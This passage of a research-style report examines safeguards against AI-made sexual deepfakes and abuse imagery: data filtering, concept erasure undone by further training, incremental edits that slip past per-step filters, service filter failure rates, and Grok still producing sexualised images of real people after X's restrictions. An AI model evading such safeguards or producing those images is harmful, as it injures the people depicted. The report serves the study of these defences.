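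The researchers then trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets. They couldn't legally or ethically test for CSAM, so they used a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results. They measured difficulty by the number of attempts, *n*, that a user needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, this is the smallest *n* for which:

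1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts, so more than one attempt in five succeeded. A useful filter would have to reduce the success rate *r* enormously. Even if only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, a user would need about 30,000 attempts, and a computer making a picture every five seconds could finish them in less than two days.

Children in pictures from filtered models looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Further training reduced that gap to about three years, and the filtered models then needed either the same number of attempts as an unfiltered model or one more. Filtering made no significant difference once the researchers had adapted a model to show a particular child.

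To find out what a perfect filter could do, Creţu and colleagues chose a cartoon character that first appeared after an existing model was trained. They couldn't get the model to draw the character with prompts alone, but after further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to models whose parameters stay private and none to open-weight models.

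Glasses are an imperfect substitute for sexual content. They are a small addition to a face, so they may be easier for a model to combine with a child than something that changes the whole picture. The exact number of attempts may therefore not apply to CSAM. The finding about further training is more likely to apply, because it held for a concept that was absent from the model's training data.

Filtering out images of children also affected harmless pictures. Standard quality scores hardly changed, but one filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and prompts for "woman" or "mother" were less likely to produce young women. Quality scores average over many subjects, so they can miss damage to a few.

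### How much filtering lowers harmful output

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of filtering for harmful content in general. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which develops image models. The team trained the same model several times, changing only the training pictures. A classifier labelled a picture unsafe if it fit any of nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. The team then gave each model 9,000 prompts meant to produce unsafe pictures and 1,000 harmless prompts.

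| Unsafe share of about 8 million training pictures | Unsafe output from harmful prompts | Unsafe output from harmless prompts | Distance from real photographs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% | 28.1 |
| 1.2% (the original collection) | 22.8% | 0.9% | 27.9 |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% | 28.0 |
| 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% | 27.7 |

The last column is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common quality score that compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures. It barely changed, so filtering did not measurably reduce ordinary image quality.

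Removing every flagged picture from the original collection cut unsafe output from harmful prompts by about a fifth. Friedrich and colleagues emphasise a larger cut of about 35%, but its baseline is a dataset whose unsafe share they had raised to 5%. The smaller figure is a better guide for a developer whose data resemble the original collection.

The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. A model trained on 7.9 million pictures, 96,000 of them unsafe, produced unsafe output for 20.6% of all prompts. When the same 96,000 were in a collection of one million, the rate was 26.2%. Filtering worked about equally well at both sizes, but the experiment did not test collections of billions of pictures, which some commercial models are trained on.

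Even the strictest filtering left much of the unsafe output. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe, the rate of unsafe output across all prompts fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Very few unsafe pictures can have slipped through, so the researchers think the model was composing unsafe scenes from safe parts. Replacing the component that interprets prompts with one designed to avoid unsafe associations lowered the rate more, from 16.6% to 9.6%.

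Later training undid most of the benefit. Developers commonly improve a model's style by training it further on attractive pictures, and the team did this with each model, using only pictures that all four classifiers had judged safe. The unsafe share of the fully filtered model's output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It was still the safest model, but its lead over the one trained on the original collection shrank from 4 percentage points to at most about 1.3. A developer who tests a model only before this further training could greatly overestimate how safe the released version is.

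Filtering had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content, and no clear relationship with hate or self-harm. This makes sense because a model needs to have learned what a naked body looks like to draw one, whereas a hateful picture can consist entirely of ordinary objects. Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. Unsafe output rose by about six percentage points a year, but nudity stayed flat, which suggests that developers have been filtering nudity and little else.

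These figures do not measure NCII or CSAM. The team could not legally test for illegal content, and an image the classifier flagged as unsafe could be an ordinary artistic nude.

### Erasing a concept after training

Training a large model again from the beginning is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to suppress a concept in a finished one. This is called concept erasure. At each step of generating a picture, the model predicts which part of it is noise, and many methods change how a prompt affects that prediction. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, use a training objective that works as follows for a given noisy picture:

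- *B* is the original model's prediction with a blank prompt.
- *C* is the original model's prediction when the prompt names the unwanted concept.
- *E* is the new model's prediction for that same concept.
- *λ* is a positive number that sets the strength of the erasure.

The difference *C* − *B* is the effect of asking for the concept. Training gives the new model a target in the opposite direction:

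*T* = *B* − *λ*(*C* − *B*)

It then adjusts the parameters to make (*E* − *T*)² as small as possible. If *B* is 0.5, *C* is 0.8 and *λ* is 1, the target *T* is 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.2. A prompt that used to push the prediction up by 0.3 now pushes it down by 0.3, away from the unwanted picture. A real prediction contains thousands of numbers, and the squared errors are added together.

This objective changes the model's response to certain words. It doesn't necessarily erase the model's stored information about how the concept looks, so other wording may still produce images of it.

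### How researchers score erasure

Researchers give the altered model a set of prompts and count how often the unwanted concept appears, sometimes adding prompts designed to defeat the erasure. They also check whether its harmless pictures still look good and match their captions.

Failure rates depend heavily on what each study counts as a failure, so rates from separate studies are not comparable. Many studies use the same nudity detector, NudeNet, with different settings. *Haste Makes Waste?* used a confidence threshold of 0.2 and counted five kinds of exposed body part. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) used a threshold of 0.6 but counted nine kinds, including bare feet, armpits and bellies. A picture of someone in sandals could count as nudity in the second study but not in the first. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*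 (2026) used a threshold of 0.45 and added a second AI judge because the detector makes mistakes. *VisualErase* (2026) counted only recognisable explicit anatomy, and its results differed substantially from those of the detector alone.

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) ran the same tests on five erasure methods. Four of the methods used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is now old. The next table shows the share of pictures in which the harmful concept still appeared, calculated from the published success scores. It covers seven kinds of harmful content, including sexual content, hate and self-harm.

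| Model | Harmful output when the prompt named the concept | Harmful output when a long prompt described it indirectly | Similar but harmless subjects drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.9% | 39.4% | 63.1% |
| With CA | 40.5% | 34.0% | 58.6% |
| With ESD | 19.5% | 29.3% | 48.0% |
| With UCE | 37.6% | 33.3% | 61.9% |
| With MACE | 18.6% | 34.5% | 57.0% |

MACE cut harmful output by 65% when the prompt named the concept, but by only 12% when the prompt described it. ESD achieved a 26% cut with descriptions, but did the most damage to similar harmless subjects. The fifth method, on a newer version of Stable Diffusion, hardly reduced harmful output for either kind of prompt.

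The published scores can make erasure look more effective than it is, because the original model often failed to draw the concept anyway. On prompts that named the concept, MACE scored 81.4%, but the original model already scored 47.1%.

Some studies of new methods report much better results. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) gives a score of zero for remaining nudity and describes this as complete removal. That result comes from prompts that explicitly asked for nudity, which are the easiest kind to suppress. Given the tests by Wei and colleagues, a perfect score on such prompts is weak evidence that the model has lost the ability to generate nudity.

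### How much returns after further training

Further training can often restore erased abilities, even unintentionally. Li and colleagues used several methods to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion, then trained each resulting model further on harmless pictures unrelated to nudity. All six earlier methods became less effective. The table compares two of them.

| | Co-Erasing | ResAlign |
|---|---|---|
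| Nudity from ordinary test prompts, before | 2% | 12% |
| Nudity from ordinary test prompts, after | 30% | 14% |
| Nudity from prompts designed to defeat the erasure, before | 12% | 38% |
| Nudity from prompts designed to defeat the erasure, after | 77% | 38% |

Co-Erasing looked much better than the other method before the further training but was much worse afterwards, so a developer who compared the two only before release would have chosen the one that failed.

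Li and colleagues propose a method that avoids changing the parts of a model that further training tends to leave alone or restore. In a test that erased the concept of guns, failures on ordinary prompts rose only from 0% to 6%. They acknowledge that no method they know of, including their own, guarantees protection against someone who deliberately teaches the concept again. Kamachee and colleagues describe other methods that can withstand a limited amount of such training.

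This weakness matters much less for a hosted service, because its operator controls any further training, can retest the model afterwards, and can replace a model that fails. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control at release. People keep their copies when the developer publishes a safer version, and one skilled person can restore a removed ability and share the result with thousands of people who couldn't do it themselves. Retraining is also cheap. Hawkins and colleagues found that 80% of the "Celebrity" models on Civitai were small add-on files, which cost far less to make than a new model.

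### What developers chose

Kamachee and Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, led a study of how such choices relate to misuse. They compared two image models from 2022. OpenAI filtered sexual content from the training data of DALL-E 2, kept the model on its own computers and checked requests and outputs. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used it to make NCII of particular people at scale. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 with open weights and little screening of its training data, and versions of it became common tools for making NCII.

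That comparison can't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of hosting, because DALL-E 2 had both. Successive versions of Stable Diffusion are a better test because all of them had open weights. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of each version on Civitai.

| Version | First released | Sexual content in the training data | Sexual variants | Sexual variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
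| 1.x | August 2022 | Little screening | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x | November 2022 | Filtered | 186 | 20 |
| XL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 69 |

The filtered version had about 200 times fewer sexual variants than its predecessor. But the ratios in the last column imply that it also had about 80 times fewer variants of other kinds, roughly 930 compared with 76,000. Most of the difference therefore arose because few people adapted the filtered model for any purpose. The ratio of sexual variants to other variants fell by a factor of about 2.4.

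The filter may have caused some of this unpopularity. Users complained online that version 2.0 couldn't produce sexual content, and one said people had abandoned it for that reason. But users also complained about its pictures of celebrities and its imitation of artists, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design may have contributed. The figures support the claim that filtering discourages sexual use, but not that it reduces such use 200-fold. The figures also cover all sexual content, much of which may show invented adults.

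Most developers of open-weight video models have said very little about safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues read the documents for ten popular families of these models and wrote to the developers, but only one replied.

| Safeguard | Families for which a developer reported it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from the training data | 2 of 10 |
| Removing the ability after training, or making it harder to restore | 0 of 10 |
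| Testing for sexual output | 2 of 10 |
| Releasing in stages, with the weights last | 0 of 10 |
| Licence terms that prohibit NCII | 5 of 10 |

Some developers may have used safeguards without reporting them, and the researchers read only English-language documents. But the most common measure, a licence term, is also the weakest, because a developer can't enforce it on someone's private computer. None of the ten reported testing whether further training would bring sexual output back.

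A developer's statement that it filtered its training data doesn't prove the filtering worked either. Alibaba said in one sentence that it had filtered all the training data for its Wan video models. Yet Wan accounted for about 62% of the search results for sexual variants in the study's sample from Civitai and an archive of that site, compared with 41% of the results for other variants. Outsiders don't know what Alibaba removed, so they can't tell whether its filter was too weak or users retrained the model.

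### How strict release standards should be

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers who release capable open-weight video models without filtering or later safeguards foreseeably contribute to harm. They say an imperfect barrier can still help because many of the people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare this with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is only partly convincing, because someone who can't find a pirated film may buy it instead, while a boy who can't retrain a model may use a nudify service whose operator has already retrained one.

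A stronger argument for filtering is that it reduced harmful output without measurable loss of quality in the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues. Arkansas already allows its attorney general to sue the developer of an image generator used to make illegal deepfakes if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards".

The main argument against strict standards is that they burden legitimate users. Adults can make sexual images of invented people or, with consent, of themselves, and a model needs much the same abilities to make those images as to make NCII. Some countries may protect such images as free expression. Erasing a concept from a model also makes it worse at depicting similar, harmless subjects, and removing images of children from training data discards many pictures that contain no children. Staged release is harder for universities and small companies than for large companies.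 Open-weight models also help researchers study safety, and they prevent a few companies from controlling the technology.

These drawbacks differ so much between filtering measures that each should be judged separately. Screening for known CSAM prevents no legitimate use. Filtering adult sexual content from a general-purpose model has a modest drawback, since adults who want such images could use a specialised model with its own consent rules. Removing every picture of a child is much harder to justify for an open-weight model, because it has side effects and further training easily reverses it.

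A reasonable standard would also require developers to test a model after further training and publish the results. It could not require proof that nobody can restore the ability. No known method provides such proof, so the requirement would amount to a ban on open-weight image models.

Opponents can fairly object that anyone who dislikes the new standard can keep using an older model. That limits what the standard could achieve for still images, which older models already produce realistically. The objection is weaker when a new model can do something its predecessors could not. The IWF's count of AI videos surged only in 2025, when new open-source video models came out. Older image models had been available throughout, but they could not make realistic video.

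## Blocking requests and outputs in a running service

The company that runs a hosted generator can refuse any request and change its filters quickly. The effect on harmful imagery depends on how often the filters fail and whether the company applies them everywhere people can access the model.

### From the account to the finished picture

An operator can start by limiting who uses the service and what they upload. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in 2025, it admitted people by invitation. It also restricted uploads of video and of images showing photorealistic people, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and safeguards. Restricting uploads this way prevents many fakes made from a stranger's photograph, but it also prevents people from animating their own family pictures. Charging for access is a weaker barrier. A subscriber with a credit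 card on file is easier to identify, at least in theory (Fortune, 2026), but can still make the same requests.

The operator can then screen the request and any photograph uploaded with it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an AI model that checks the request and refuses it if it breaks the company's rules. A separate "safety reasoning model" examines the text and the uploaded picture together, because a request to change someone's clothes may be harmless for a cartoon character but abusive if the picture shows a classmate. OpenAI also checks uploads against hashes of known CSAM and uses a classifier from Thorn to look for CSAM that isn't on any hash list.

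A request that passes these checks reaches the generator, which may itself refuse or draw something milder. The safety model then examines the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it. For Sora 2, OpenAI checks the video's frames, a transcript of the sound and a written description of the scene.

The operator can also review a user's record and suspend people who keep trying to make harmful pictures. This makes imperfect filters much more effective. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the filters. A user would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of getting a harmful picture. If the operator suspended the account after ten attempts, the chance would be about 10%.

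Data that Fontana and colleagues collected on Grok suggest that X would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, or 45%, if it had suspended each of the 170 repeat users after their first case. That assumes X caught each case immediately and nobody returned with a new account.

### Why a series of small edits is hard to judge

Many abusive edits consist of changes that would each look innocent on their own. In 75% of the Delft team's confirmed cases, users combined two or more kinds of change, such as changes to the clothing, pose and scene. In 28.4%, they asked for a particular costume, typically by supplying a picture of it, so the text of the request might not reveal the abuse. A filter that looks for sexual words or nudity would miss many of these cases.

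The problem is worse when a user makes the changes one at a time. Suppose a filter scores how sexualised a picture is from 0 to 100 and blocks any edit that raises the score by more than 20 points. Four edits of 15 points each would take an ordinary photograph from 0 to 60, and the filter would block none of them. If the filter compared each result with the original photograph instead, it would block the second edit, which brings the total to 30.

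The operator can only make that comparison if it keeps the earlier pictures and links them to the new request. It also has to decide how much change to allow, since a clothes shop editing photographs of its own models may legitimately make the same series of changes. *UniSAFE* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that handle both text and images, therefore treats gradual editing as a separate task, in which the model draws a picture and then edits it three times. A service that does well on single requests could still fail this test.

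### Measuring two kinds of failure

Researchers test a hosted service with a fixed set of requests it should refuse and another set it should fulfil. They measure how often the disallowed requests produce harmful images and how often the service refuses the allowed ones. Using the same requests each time lets them compare versions of the service, but a developer who knows the requests can train the model to refuse those in particular.

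A service could eliminate harmful output by refusing every request, so its wrongful refusals must be measured too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports an evaluation that added refusals by the company's chat model to the other safeguards on an image generator. The rate of harmful output fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, but the rate of wrongful refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common abusive requests are. If 1,000 requests in a million were disallowed, the added refusals would prevent 16 harmful pictures and block about 85,000 harmless requests. Fewer harmless requests would probably be blocked in practice, because the allowed requests in a safety test tend to be borderline. But people with a legitimate need for borderline pictures, such as a doctor preparing a leaflet on breast cancer, would be affected most.

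*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tests image-editing systems. It treats requests to make a harmful picture less harmful as ones a service should fulfil, and separately measures how often systems refuse neutral edits to harmful pictures, such as a change of brightness. A request to brighten an abusive image contains no objectionable text, so only a check of the uploaded image can catch it.

Refusal counts are also an incomplete measure of safety, because a service may accept a disallowed request and return a harmless picture. Researchers need to examine the pictures too.

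### What the services' results show

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives unusually detailed results for each check. OpenAI tested the standard version and a "thinking" version, which reasons before drawing, using prompts designed to produce pictures that break the company's rules. An AI grader classified each picture as breaking the rules or not, based on the consensus of ten judgements.

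| | Standard | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the check on the prompt | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by the check on images | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

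The thinking version's filters caught a smaller share of harmful images, but its final failure rate was almost the same because the model generated far fewer of them. Comparing the versions on filter recall alone would wrongly suggest that the thinking version was less safe.

The standard version's two checks tended to miss the same pictures. If their errors had been independent, about 20 pictures would have got past both checks instead of 27. The grader may also have missed some harmful pictures, which would then count as successes.

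OpenAI ran a similar test in September 2026 on two new models, which it calls Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 for comparison.

| Model | All prompts: harmful picture shown | Sexual prompts: safe picture generated | Sexual prompts: blocked | Sexual prompts: harmful picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 1.09% | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Flare | 1.41% | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | 1.64% | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

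For sexual content, safety depended almost entirely on the filters, since only 10% to 15% of the prompts led to a safe picture. The evidence that the new models did better on these prompts is weak. The published percentages fit a set of 193 sexual prompts, with one failure for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. Both new models had a 0% failure rate for extremism, but those percentages fit a set of only 39 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 9%. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in the rate of harmful pictures shown was statistically significant.

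Images 2.0 had a failure rate of 0.87% in the April test and 1.64% in September. The evaluations differed, so the increase doesn't show that the model became less safe, and a failure rate means little unless readers know what the test measured. Neither system card reports how often the filters blocked harmless requests.

Outside testers have found much higher failure rates with their own prompts. In the *AnimalFarm* audit, GPT Image 2 returned hateful pictures for about two thirds of the text-only requests, whereas OpenAI's September test of Images 2.0 found a 0.36% failure rate for hate. The audit asked for human-like characters such as talking animals, and filters designed around hatred of real groups may miss these.

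*A Safety Report* tested two other image generators on the same prompts and rated 52% of outputs from Google's Nano Banana Pro as safe, against 40% for Seedream 4.5. Both did poorly on violent and disturbing content. Google's model often altered a request to produce a milder picture, while Seedream either blocked a request or let it through, and the resulting images tended to be highly toxic. These rates aren't comparable with those for OpenAI's model because the prompts and definitions were different.

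None of these tests estimates how many harmful pictures a service produces, because that also depends on how often people ask for them. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) says people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. If one request in 10,000 were an attempt at a forbidden sexual picture, and 0.52% of those attempts succeeded, the service would produce about 2,000 of them a week.

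### X's two restrictions on Grok

Grok is the best case for studying what happens when an operator adds safeguards to a service already in heavy use. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January 2026, then banned revealing edits of real people on 14 January. The ban applied to paying users too, and X said it had "implemented technological measures" to enforce it (Euronews, 2026).

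The volume of images had risen from about 35,000 a day in late December to 490,000 a day during the surge. Conger and colleagues report that the payment limit then reduced the volume significantly. AI Forensics had found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images from 25 December to 1 January, but the share was below 10% by 13 to 14 January. The group's brief doesn't give the size of the later sample, but a drop of more than 40 percentage points is too large to be sampling error in any reasonably sized sample.

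Most of this drop came before the second restriction, unless X put the restriction in place before announcing it. AI Forensics measured the lower share on 13 and 14 January, and X announced the restriction only on the 14th.

The payment limit probably can't explain the whole drop either. Verified users, most of whom pay for their status, made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If their requests stayed the same, the loss of other users alone could have cut the overall share from 53% to 10% only if the share was already 10% among verified users and about 65% among everyone else (0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65% = 53%). A gap that wide is possible but seems unlikely. X may have tightened its filters without saying so, subscribers may have become more cautious once regulators were investigating, or the craze may have been fading.

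A lower share doesn't always mean fewer images. The next table applies AI Forensics' shares to the New York Times' daily volumes, with two assumptions about the volume after the restrictions.

| Period | Images a day | Share in minimal attire | Such images a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine days before the surge | 34,600 | 53% | 18,300 |
| Surge | 489,000 | 53% | 259,000 |
| Afterwards, if volume had not fallen | 489,000 | 10% | 48,900 |
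| Afterwards, if volume fell by 80% | 97,800 | 10% | 9,800 |

In the third row, the share has fallen by four fifths, but Grok still makes more than twice as many of these images as before the surge. Volume did fall, so the number of these images on the public account almost certainly dropped by more than 80% from its peak. At a share of 10%, it dropped below the late-December level only if Grok made fewer than about 183,000 images a day.

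### Why the 3% is not a further fall

The Delft team's figure of roughly 3% for 19 February to 27 March is not directly comparable with AI Forensics' figures, which fell from 53% to under 10%. AI Forensics counted images by how they looked, whereas the Delft team counted conversations in which Grok fulfilled an explicit request about a real person.

Suppose 100 conversations each produce one image, and ten show a person in minimal attire. Four of those people are invented and three were already in swimwear in the original photograph, which leaves three whom Grok sexualised on request. AI Forensics' method would give 10% and the Delft method 3%. The Delft method can also count images that AI Forensics' method leaves out, such as a clothed woman in a sexual pose.

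In the Delft team's five weeks of data, the daily rate was mostly in the low single digits, peaked once at just over 6%, and did not decline steadily.

The data also show that Grok was still making revealing edits weeks after X announced a ban on them. X may have blocked some kinds of clothing more thoroughly than others. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear, compared with 54.1% for sexualised outfits in general. Conger and colleagues had noticed something similar in January, when Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. However, there are no comparable figures from before the ban, so the low share for swimwear may have another cause.

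### The routes that stayed open

X's restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website. The app still let people generate pictures without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). AI Forensics found that people could make far more explicit pictures through the app and website than on X.

Common Sense Media tested Grok's app, website and public account between November 2025 and January 2026, using accounts that represented teenagers. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that as of 15 January it was still "relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes from Grok with a free account. The public account required a subscription by then, so at least some of these pictures probably came from the app or website. The assessment is evidence that the safeguards failed, but it gives no success rate to show how often.

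Reuters reporters tested Grok in mid and late January. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the public account no longer produced such images in the same volume, but that the chatbot still made them after the reporters warned it that the people shown were vulnerable or would feel humiliated. These cases should have been easy to block for a safeguard that considered the request, because the reporters had stated the harm outright.

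Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a Wired investigation in June found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. Some may predate the restrictions, so this is better evidence of a failure to remove pictures than of a failure to block new ones.

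### The company's account and the regulators' findings

X and Grok's developer, xAI, blamed users' requests and "adversarial hacking", according to Common Sense Media. That is a poor explanation for the surge because AI Forensics found that users had needed only simple, direct requests, and Common Sense Media's testers avoided sophisticated techniques. When Reuters asked about its results, xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

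The company may also have had too few people to review misuse. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

Ofcom, Britain's regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called the new measures "a welcome development" but continued the case. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction and announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok using Ofcom-managed accounts and devices.

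Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, gives no results from that audit and makes no finding on whether X broke the law. Ofcom had by then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It found that accounts without age verification could sometimes see pornography on X. The company corrected this problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

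The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act and had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under that law assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM on the platform as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok, either as part of its service or as a related system.

AI Forensics considers Grok's own app and website outside the Act. If so, European regulators have the same gap in their powers as Ofcom, and it covers the part of the service that X's January measures left open. The EU's new ban on AI nudification tools, which took effect in the first week of December, may help close this gap because it targets the tools instead of the platforms where people share the results.

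## Checking whether removal reduces the total or moves it elsewhere

X's restrictions left other routes open, so some people Grok refused on X may have gone to the Grok app, a nudify service or a model on their own computer. Similarly, after a platform deletes an image or a court closes a site, people can keep making and sharing just as many images elsewhere.

To measure this displacement, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose a site with 1,000 new posts a week closes, and similar sites have a combined 4,000. A few months later, the similar sites have 4,700. The total has fallen from 5,000 to 4,700, but the effect of the closure depends on how many posts all the sites would have had without it.

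| Without the closure | Closed site | Other sites | Total | Effect of the closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 300 fewer posts |
| Growth of 10% | 1,100 | 4,400 | 5,500 | 800 fewer posts |
| Decline of 10% | 900 | 3,600 | 4,500 | 200 more posts |

The researcher therefore needs counts from before the event and from the places people might move to. The hardest part is finding a comparison group, meaning activity that the event did not affect but that would have followed the same trend.

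### The closure of MrDeepfakes

Sexual deepfakes have moved from one site to another before. In February 2018, Reddit banned a deepfake forum with over 90,000 subscribers. Many of its members moved to MrDeepfakes, which opened about a week later and eventually had more than 650,000 users.

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had indicated he would sign. A week later MrDeepfakes closed. A notice on the site said that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn and that the site had lost too much data to continue. Nobody has confirmed that the vote prompted the provider to withdraw.

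Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as one combined event and looked for its effects on three other sites. They collected posts from November 2024 to the end of September 2025. They withhold the names of two of the sites:

- Site A is a forum for sexual media with 2.7 million registered users. One section is for fakes of real adults who are well known enough to meet its rules.
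- Site B is an image site where users choose the labels for their own posts, including "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".
- The third is the "Adult Requests" board on 4chan. Users post a photograph of someone and ask others to make a nude or sexual picture from it.

The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and classed 86.1% as requests for synthetic NCII. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

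### How a synthetic control works

The study's method is called a synthetic control, a name that has nothing to do with AI. It builds a comparison out of several other categories, because no single one is likely to match the deepfake category well:

1. Researchers count weekly posts in the deepfake category and in other pornographic categories on the same site, which they call donors.
2. Using only the weeks before the event, software gives each donor a weight. No weight can be negative, and together they must add up to one. The software chooses the weights that make the donors' weighted average follow the deepfake category as closely as possible.
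3. The researchers keep those weights and calculate the same average for the weeks after the event. This is their estimate of the counterfactual.
4. They subtract it from the actual number of deepfake posts.

In this invented example, the software has given two donors a weight of one half each.

| Week | Donor 1 | Donor 2 | Synthetic control | Deepfake posts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before | 80 | 120 | 100 | 102 | +2 |
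| 2, before | 100 | 120 | 110 | 109 | −1 |
| 3, before | 120 | 120 | 120 | 121 | +1 |
| 4, after | 140 | 120 | 130 | 150 | +20 |
| 5, after | 160 | 120 | 140 | 170 | +30 |

Deepfake posts rose from an average of about 111 a week to 160. But the donors used for comparison were also growing, so the estimated effect of the event is only 25 of the 49 extra weekly posts.

To judge whether a gap is unusual, researchers compare its size before and after the event. Here the average squared gap is 2 before (4 + 1 + 1, divided by 3) and 650 after (400 + 900, divided by 2), a ratio of 325. They then repeat the calculation for each donor as if the event had affected it instead. These are placebo tests, since the event should not have changed the donors. If the deepfake category has the highest ratio of 27 categories, the p-value is 1 in 27, or 0.037. With only ten categories, the p-value can't go below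 0.10, however large the change.

### More posts on all three sites

The next table gives the results for posts. The third column divides each gap by the category's average weekly posts over the whole study.

| Category | Average weekly gap | Relative size | Rank of its ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | About 50% | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | About 12% | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
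| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 | About 8% | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 | About −14% | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | +3,294 | About 33% | 1st of 10 | 0.10 |

Site A also gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, and Site B's AI category gained 11 more than expected. The study counts people as newly active if they had not posted for two months.

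The 4chan figure covers replies as well as requests. Threads on the board averaged about 12 posts, so 3,294 extra posts would amount to roughly 280 extra threads a week. If 86.1% of those were requests for synthetic NCII, that would be about 240 more requests a week.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure moved activity between sites without reducing it. They found no evidence that the three sites were removing the material.

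### Whether the vote and the closure caused the rise

Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 4chan result is weak by itself, because its p-value of 0.10 is above the usual limit of 0.05 and the researchers count it as significant only because no lower value was possible. But if the sites were independent and nothing unusual had happened to these categories, the chance of all three ranking first would be 1 in 13,770 (10 × 27 × 51). Allowing for the other two categories tested on Site B would at most roughly triple that chance.

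The rankings show that these categories grew unusually fast compared with other pornography, but not why. AI tools were improving quickly in 2025, which may explain the growth, since it could have made deepfake categories outgrow the others even without the vote or the closure. A comparison built mostly from ordinary pornography can't account for growth specific to AI.

Site B's results fit that explanation at least as well as they fit displacement. Its "AI-generated" label can include images of invented people, so growth there may not be growth in NCII. The number of posts labeled "Fakes", a label specifically for images altered to look like someone else, did not change significantly. The researchers acknowledge that users may also have changed how they label the same kinds of post.

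On Site A, the rise began in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed, so the closure can't have started it, although it may have prolonged it. The researchers reran the analysis using 16 March as the event date, which was a British deadline for websites to assess their risks of illegal content. The average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week, but the ratio used in the placebo test rose from 79 to 635 because the earlier date moves the first weeks of divergence out of the "before" period. This suggests that mid-March is closer to the real turning point. Users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one.

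4chan's timing problem is different because the whole site was offline from 14 to 25 April, and activity didn't recover until about 19 May. The method partly accounts for this, since the outage affected the donor boards too. If people who made requests returned faster than other users, the gap would be too large in the first weeks, but the outage is a poor explanation for a gap that lasted until September.

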